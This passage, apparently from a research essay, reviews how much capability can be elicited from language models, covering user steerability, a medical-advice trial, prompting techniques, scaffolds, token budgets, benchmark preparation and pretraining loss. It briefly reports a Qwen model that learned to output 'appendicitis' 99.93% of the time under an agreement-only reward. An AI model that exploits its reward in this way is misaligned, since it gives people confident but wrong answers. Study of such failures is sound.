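Old and new users can both fall well short of what their model can do, and a crossed design would not reveal it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's shortfall into two parts:

best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − model's best result) + (model's best result − user's result).

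Vafa and colleagues call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. The steerability gap is close to an elicitation gap, except that it concerns what a particular person wanted. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the best result a model could have given. They solved this by having a model generate a picture and then asking people to get the same model to produce it again. Because the model has already produced the picture, any failure to reproduce it must come from steering.

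Vafa and colleagues tested ten image models by having 277 people try to reproduce 554 target pictures, with five prompts allowed per picture. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of this small improvement may have been luck, because software that rewrote the first prompt without seeing the target achieved more than half of it. Letting people choose among suggested images, instead of rewriting their text, more than doubled the improvement. A new interface can therefore produce a large gain for users without changing which pictures the model can make. Vafa and colleagues report similar difficulties in a smaller study of language models.

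Medical advice is a more consequential example. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

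When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did no worse on the course of action and clearly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

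A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also made errors. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was advised to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

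The larger loss came afterwards, when people decided which suggestions to accept. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists contained 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone who copied every condition the model mentioned would have included a relevant one about twice as often as participants did.

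The difference between 94.9% and 34.5% comes partly from users leaving out details and partly from the model failing to ask for them. The doctors who wrote the scenarios had already decided which details mattered, and the models working alone benefited from that selection. A real patient does not know what to mention, which is why doctors ask questions. A model that fails to ask them lacks a skill that the test of models alone did not measure, so the whole difference should not be counted as capability that users failed to elicit.

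Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios. Researchers therefore cannot rely on simulated users to measure what real users get from a model. The three models in the trial are now at least two generations out of date, and Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap.

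In practical work the evidence is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was not significant, and only nine people finished, so this comparison could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. Pooled results from all the tasks suggest that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than none. Participants had four hours of training in using the models but still struggled to get accurate answers to specific questions,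 and the models often made mistakes. The trial did not test what an expert could have got from the same models, so we don't know how much of the difficulty came from the users.

### Capability overhang

The term "capability overhang" now often refers to abilities that a model has but people are not using. In 2022 Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, used it for abilities that researchers had not yet thought to test for. In March 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that GPT-4 had an overhang, as GPT-3 did before it, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do, so they did not know all the ways people might misuse it. In the notation used earlier, Clark was warning that S\*, the best score anyone has found, may be well below the best score possible.

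By 2026, "capability overhang" more often meant known abilities that customers leave unused. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them. That is closer to S\* − S₀, but OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, rather than measuring scores. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. Among active users of OpenAI's paid service for large companies, 19% had never tried the data analysis tool and 14% had never used reasoning.

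According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the same ratio as users at the frontier using "seven times the amount of intelligence", but a count of tokens does not support that. Someone who asks for a recipe needs few reasoning tokens and may already be getting the best answer the model can give. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it compares light users with heavy ones rather than with the limit of what the tools can do.

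Most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026) that talk of a "capability gap" lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a need. On this view, many light users have no task on which the extra capability would help them, so they are not failing to elicit it. OpenAI's figures are compatible with both this explanation and a capability gap. A better test would be to choose some light users at random, teach them to use the reasoning and data analysis tools on work they already do, and see whether that work improves.

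## How much more can be got from a model without changing it?

To find the most a model can do without changing its weights, researchers vary the prompt, the tools, the software that runs the model and the amount of text it may generate. A gain from these changes does not necessarily mean the model already had the capability, because a prompt can contain the method and a tool can do the hard part of the work.

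### Worked examples and chains of thought

The few-shot prompts that people wrote for GPT-3 usually paired each sample question with only its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working between the question and the answer and called it a chain of thought. One of their examples asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11.

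With eight such examples, Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. When the examples gave only the answers, it solved 17.9%. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task had set the previous record of 55%.

Writing out the working helps a model because it allows more computation between the question and the answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little if it answers at once. Every token it produces also becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use each intermediate result to compute the next one.

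Wei and colleagues checked this explanation with three control prompts on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters:

| What the examples contain | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the working | 6.1% |
| The working, then the answer | 14.3% |

The most informative control puts the working after the answer. The prompt still holds the same eight worked solutions, but the model has to answer before it can use any working of its own, and the gain disappears. The solutions in the prompt are therefore not enough to produce the gain. The dots were meant to test whether extra tokens help even when they have no content, but that control is weaker because the number of dots matched the length of the equation, which is shorter than a full chain of thought.

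All these prompts still included worked solutions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) removed them and added only "Let's think step by step" before each answer. The same phrase raised scores on arithmetic, on symbolic tasks such as joining the last letters of several words, and on logical puzzles about dates and shuffled objects. The phrase contains no instructions for any of these tasks, so the methods must have come from the weights. These gains are therefore better evidence of a latent capability than gains from prompts with worked solutions.

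Wording of this kind matters less for current models, which developers train to reason before they answer. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they varied between runs with the same prompt and settings.

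### A base model with three examples

A prompt can also make a base model behave like a chat assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every request. This text, which they call URIAL, describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample exchanges. The sample answers restate the question, work through numbered points and end with a friendly summary, much as ChatGPT's answers did.

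The team collected 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
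| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

An evaluator who tried only the simple template would have credited tuning with a gain of 1.57 points on the small Llama model. URIAL recovers 1.43 of those points, or 91%, and it scores higher than tuning on the other two models. But these scores measure how highly GPT-4 rates an answer, and the sample answers show the base model the style that such judges rate highly, so the scores are weak evidence about harder abilities. Lin and colleagues found that the open models were weak at coding and maths with or without tuning, and said that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents.

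They also compared the models token by token. A tuned Llama 2 wrote an answer, and at each position the team checked which token the base model ranked first given the same preceding text. The two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers mostly appeared where the models agreed.

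The percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. On its own, it would have diverged at the first token where the two models disagreed. Disagreements would come every four or five tokens if they were evenly spread, but they are more common near the start, where one token can decide whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. The comparison shows only that the base model can continue a good answer, not that it can start one.

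*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted base models were competitive, but they matched their tuned versions in only two cases, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, they did significantly worse. The paper suggests this is because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. If so, a better prompt might close some of the gap. So far, a fixed prompt reproduces most of what tuning adds to a first reply but much less of what it adds to a conversation, which ChatGPT's dialogue training was meant to improve.

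### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 39 points on word problems and a gain of 1.43 points on a quality scale are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Take a model trained with compute C, and let C′ be the compute that a model would need to reach the same score without the new technique. Then

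compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of a smaller PaLM model more than using about nine times the training compute did. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 9.6% of the problems when prompted with ordinary examples and 29.9% when the examples included chains of thought. The 540-billion-parameter version solved only 17.9% with ordinary examples. Both versions trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size.

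The gain of nine is a lower bound, since the prompted small model beat the large one by 12 points. A straight line through the two models' ordinary scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale, puts the gain near 200, but nobody trained a model big enough to check. Another error inflates the estimate, because the definition assumes that developers use training compute in the best way, and 780 billion tokens is very little for a model with 540 billion parameters. A better-trained large model would have made the prompt look less effective.

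The figure also depends on the model and the task. The same examples slightly lowered the score of the smallest PaLM, from 4.9% to 4.1%, which makes the gain less than one. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chains of thought on most other benchmarks and with more recent models. They worked from other teams' published results and don't have much confidence in any single estimate, but most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would. The prompt can also make each answer ten times as expensive to generate.

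A large compute-equivalent gain shows that a technique is useful, but not whether the capability was already in the model. Davidson and colleagues estimated InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found none on many standard language benchmarks. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned a little to use tools, including a calculator, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at maths, for a gain of more than 20.

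### The same model in different scaffolds

Most tests of agents now run the model inside a scaffold. The simplest common design, ReAct, has the model take an action, see the result and choose the next action, repeating until it finishes. More complex scaffolds add planning stages or have several copies of the model propose and rate each step.

Measurements of how much this matters disagree widely. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear effect on time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which rates several possible actions before carrying one out. It then ran each model in its developer's coding product, Claude Code or Codex. To check how much the results depended on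 chance, METR recalculated them on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant.

These products are designed for users who check in on the work, but METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, when no one could reply. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the products do better with a user present.

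Other comparisons found larger differences. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, compared with a difference of 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

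The 28-point difference leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it to 14. A more serious problem, which Starace acknowledges, is that the scaffolds did not have the same tools. The two with a planning stage used a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct, which did worst with Opus on these tasks, had a web browser instead. We can't tell from the experiment whether planning helped Opus or search was a better tool than the browser.

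A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its success rate much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds on two models and found success rates within 8 points of each other, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They found that, at a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. Most of their comparisons were between one general-purpose scaffold and others built for a particular benchmark, and the specialised scaffolds may not work as well elsewhere. On GAIA, the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

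Most of these results fit the idea that a scaffold matters a lot when the alternative lacks something the task needs, and much less when the alternative already has the basics. METR's earlier work on GPT-4 fits too, since better tools and prompts added only 8 points to a simple agent that already worked.

### The same model with a larger budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most systematic measurements of what extra computing brings when the model and scaffold stay the same. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and repeated chances to submit an answer. The average gains over the usual budget were:

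| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

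The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The small gains in software engineering understate how much tokens matter there, because the usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet the models had almost nothing to gain from a larger one. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

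The largest effect was in cybersecurity. AISI estimated the length of task, again measured in skilled human time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. By contrast, when METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. The two findings are compatible if 8 million tokens were already enough for nearly every METR task the model could do. AISI found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

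More thinking can also make answers worse. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models budgets of 64 to 4,096 tokens per question. Accuracy fell with a larger budget on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, even after they accounted for answers that ran out of tokens. The models' ranking also changed with the budget. On the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues used, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. A model may therefore score best when it uses only part of its budget.

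Budgets also complicate comparisons between scaffolds, because an elaborate scaffold often lets the model use more compute. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) studied web agents with added components for storing skills and memories. Much of their advantage disappeared when a plain agent could use a similar number of tokens on extra steps. A scaffold can increase token use even if it adds no information. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) had Codex stop and report any difficulty before continuing, and both scores and token use rose on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The extra thinking is a plausible cause of the higher scores, but the paper notes that better performance may also have increased token use, since an agent that reaches a further level has more work to do.

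### When a prompt is enough, was the capability there?

If a model fails a task in ordinary use but succeeds with a new prompt, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the prompt may simply have got the model to try. This explanation is less plausible the more of the solution the prompt supplied.

Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without that third attempt, they would have concluded that the model could not do the task. However, a chain-of-thought prompt for this task demonstrates how to reverse a list step by step, so its success shows that the model can follow a procedure but not whether it could have found one itself.

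Harder test cases can show how much the model contributes. In another of their tasks, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the examples showed the method using only two-word names. Given four-word names, the largest PaLM still succeeded 63.0% of the time, so it was not just copying the examples. The smallest PaLM succeeded 0.2% of the time with the same examples. A prompt that helps a large model but not a small one is drawing on an ability that only the large model has, even if the prompt also supplies the plan.

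Tools raise the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues used a separate program to do the arithmetic for the equations in the models' chains of thought. On a set of simple word problems called MAWPS, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 19.1% to 42.7%, while the largest PaLM model rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%. UL2 had often set up a problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. UL2 with a calculator solves 42.7% of these problems, but the gain does not show that the model had a latent ability to do the arithmetic.

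Feedback is a less obvious kind of help. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points in those runs and 9.3 points in the runs without feedback. The extra gain depends on a grader who knows the answers, so a user without one would not get it.

So the inference from "a prompt was enough" to "the capability was there" is strong when the prompt is short, general and works on many unrelated tasks, as Kojima's did. It is weak when the prompt is long and specific to one task. To test a case in between, an evaluator needs a control prompt that differs only in the ingredient under study. Everything else should be the same:

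- The control should contain as many examples, of the same length and on the same subjects, and give away as much about the answers. Wei and colleagues came close to this when they moved the working behind the answer.
- Both conditions need the same tools, which Starace's did not have.
- Both need the same allowance of tokens, attempts and feedback. The evaluator should also report how much each one used, because two scaffolds under the same cap can spend very different amounts.
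- The model version, the service that runs it and the machine should not change. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench with six settings for memory and other machine resources, and it succeeded more often when it had more to spare. Epoch AI cites a developer, MiniMax, that reported a 23-point difference on a benchmark between two ways of connecting to the same model.
- The final test should use questions on which nobody has tuned either prompt. Whoever tries twenty prompts and reports the best one will pick partly on luck.

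Evaluators often change several parts of the test setup at once, for good practical reasons. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The new scores are probably closer to what the models can do, but the rise does not show which change was responsible.

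It would also help to compare worked examples with a general instruction to reason that contains no method, using the same token allowance. If the instruction recovers most of the gain, the model already had the method. Otherwise, the examples may have taught the method, or the instruction may just have been a poor prompt.

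## Do newer models still lead when all are prepared the same way?

Two models can be tested with the same prompt, tools and token budget and still not be equally prepared. Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge a new release, and they can include similar material in its training. The newer model may then score higher because it was trained on more questions of that kind, even if its knowledge and reasoning are no better than the older model's.

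### Practice and leaked answers

MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has multiple-choice questions with options lettered A to D. A high score requires knowledge of the subject, but the model must also answer with a single letter and match it to the right option. A base model trained on little text in this format can get a question wrong even if it would complete the same fact correctly in an ordinary sentence. A developer can fix this by adding multiple-choice questions on almost any subject to the training data.

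Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, which covers any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. It differs from leakage, in which the test's own questions get into the training data and the model can memorise the answers. New questions of the same kind expose leakage, because memorised answers don't help with them, but they don't expose training on the test task, because practice with a format helps on new questions too.

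*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction but treats training aimed at a task as another way to deceive an evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as malpractice. A developer whose customers ask maths questions has good reason to train on maths questions. The mistake is to compare two models and credit a better design for gains that came from training on the task.

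### Fine-tuning every model on the same data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gathered more than 50 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those from before November 2023 and those from after it. Newer models have often had more pretraining compute, so a plain comparison of averages would mix the effect of compute with everything else that had changed. To separate them, the team fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

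accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- C is the compute used to pretrain the model.
- r is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.
- c is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it the first term is zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with log compute above that point.
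- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the equation fails to explain about a particular model.

Before any fine-tuning, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using MMLU's auxiliary training questions for MMLU and two large collections of worked maths problems, MetaMath and Orca-Math, for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, θ was close to zero on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. They describe the old and new models as following the same scaling law after this adjustment.

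Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, show how much the format alone can matter. Evaluators usually score them by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each answer, and by that measure the newer models had no clear lead. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered format, the newer models led.

The adjustment also changed the results for small models. Before it, performance on MMLU looked emergent, meaning it stayed at the level of guessing up to a certain scale and then rose quickly. After the common fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, so c was lower. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that such cases of emergence largely vanished, including some that a change of scoring rule could not explain. As in Hu and Frank's experiments, some small models had failed because the test demanded more than knowledge.

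A θ of zero means, surprisingly, that once all the models had practised, better data and better designs gave the newer ones no more accuracy per unit of compute than the older ones had. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, reached a very different result by training small models from scratch. They combined model recipes published in different years from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from different years. Using newer data was equivalent to increasing compute 12.0 times, and using newer recipes was equivalent to increasing it 3.7 times.

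The two findings may be compatible. Patel and Han's largest models were trained with 10^19 operations, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining, and their data covers a different period. Patel and Han also tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Newer text collections may contain more material that resembles such tests, in which case part of the twelvefold gain comes from practice. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning before the test would show how much of the gain this explains.

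### What the common training may teach

Equal preparation controls for familiarity with the format, the length and style of the expected answer, and the type of problem. It shows which model is better after the same practice, but not necessarily which was more capable before, because the practice may teach the weaker model something the stronger one already knew. If an old model scores 30% and a new one 60%, and both score 65% after training, the old model may have had the ability all along but scored poorly because of the format. It may also have learned the ability in training, while the new model had little left to learn.

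The content of the training data helps decide between these readings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that MMLU's auxiliary questions are largely reading comprehension. Practice at finding answers in a passage can teach a model to reply with a letter, but it can hardly teach it much law or medicine. The older models must already have had most of the knowledge they showed after training, so the newer models' lead on MMLU was probably mostly familiarity with the task. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence, because hundreds of thousands of worked solutions to school maths problems can teach a model how to solve such problems.

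Wang and Heckel tried to prepare models without giving them solutions. They found that ordinary fine-tuning was an unreliable way to prepare models for reasoning tests. When they trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Their alternative has two stages. The first trains the model with reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, until it has learned the format. The second trains it on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. The model attempts each question 32 times, and the procedure treats the most common final answer as correct and makes the attempts that reached it more likely. Using a different problem in the first stage changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

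The majority vote adds no information beyond what is in the model's own attempts. It mainly makes the model give the answer it already favoured more often, whether right or wrong, which is close to what Li and Liu class as elicitation. The first stage matters for the same reason. On a set of hospital cases, a small Qwen model trained without it learned to give appendicitis as its diagnosis 99.93% of the time, because the procedure rewarded only agreement. With both stages, the smallest Gemma model rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3% on the same cases.

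Wang and Heckel used the method to compare base models with versions that other teams had trained to reason. Some of those teams used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and training rewards the correct ones. The published scores of the tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 27 points above the base model's. After equal preparation, the difference almost vanished. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a version tuned with RLVR, called Oat-Zero, were similar:

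| | MATH500, as published | MATH500, after preparation | OlympiadBench, as published | OlympiadBench, after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

If a model can solve 40% of these problems after this kind of practice, its earlier score of 0.6% was not due to a lack of mathematical ability. But the published scores came from the original teams' papers, while Wang and Heckel used their own prompt and limited each answer to about 3,000 tokens. The new prompt could account for some of the base model's gain, and the token limit could partly explain why Oat-Zero scored lower than its developers reported. Testing both models directly under Wang and Heckel's conditions would separate these effects from the effect of training.

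The preparation also involves substantial training. Its second stage ran for 300 steps, each with four questions and 32 attempts per question, for a total of 38,400 attempts. On the 60 questions of the AIME mathematics competition, this means returning to each question about 20 times. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, which suggests little overfitting on MATH500 but does not rule it out on AIME. More fundamentally, the preparation put the base models through reinforcement learning on maths, much as their tuned counterparts had been. The result shows that a base model can get, without a set of solved problems, almost everything this training gave the tuned models. Whether the base model already had that capability depends on how much training still counts as elicitation.

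A lead that remains after all the models are prepared the same way is easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose developers trained it on reasoning written by a much stronger model, kept such a lead over the base models. Practice with the format cannot explain this, and the token limit would, if anything, have put the model at a disadvantage, because it is known for writing long answers. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can add reasoning ability that remains after task alignment.

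The common preparation also made benchmarks rank models more similarly. The correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another maths test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about format. Wang and Heckel cite earlier work by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt that found the same effect with supervised fine-tuning. In one example, the common preparation takes 6.6 times as much computing as a plain test. It does not suit programming, where two correct programs rarely match word for word and a majority vote provides little information. It also requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to the leading closed models.

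### Measuring the base model by its loss

Another way to compare base models is to measure how well they predict text, which is what pretraining trains them to do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one quarter gives 1.39 and a probability of one half gives 0.69. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all T tokens of a text that the model has not seen:

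loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The evaluator measures loss on the base model, before any post-training, and needs no instructions, answer format or judge. RLHF, a chat window or better-written prompts cannot lower this loss, so a fall in it is evidence that the base model changed, not that people can use it more easily. This measurement would have been useful in 2022, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from its new base model.

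OpenAI has since published such a record. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. The series begins with GPT-3.5, so it still does not show how much that model improved on GPT-3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

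These numbers look small because they are averages per token. At the old rate, the probability that models assigned to a typical 100-token passage of this code grew by a factor of about nine over a year. At the new rate, it grows by a factor of about six million.

METR estimates the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists several doubts about the data. OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

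OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have an 11% higher loss per token. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

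If the bend is real, it may show OpenAI catching up rather than discovering how to make faster progress. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had not yet exploited. If so, the steep stretch should flatten again. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. According to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

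Comparing models by loss raises a problem similar to training on the test task. A model predicts text best when it has trained on similar text, so Patel and Han could not use loss to compare models trained on different text collections. A base model that OpenAI trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily knowing more about anything else. Raschka mentions that developers are still adjusting the share of code in the training data.

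### Does lower loss mean new capabilities?

The published average loss can fall by the same amount whether or not a model gains a new capability. Suppose a model becomes 2.2% more likely to predict each token of code correctly. Its loss falls by 0.022, one year's progress at the old rate, and nobody using it would notice. Now suppose its predictions improve only on the one token in a hundred that depends on understanding what a program does. If its probability of the right token there rises from 10% to 90%, the loss also falls by 0.022, but the model can now do something it could not do before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

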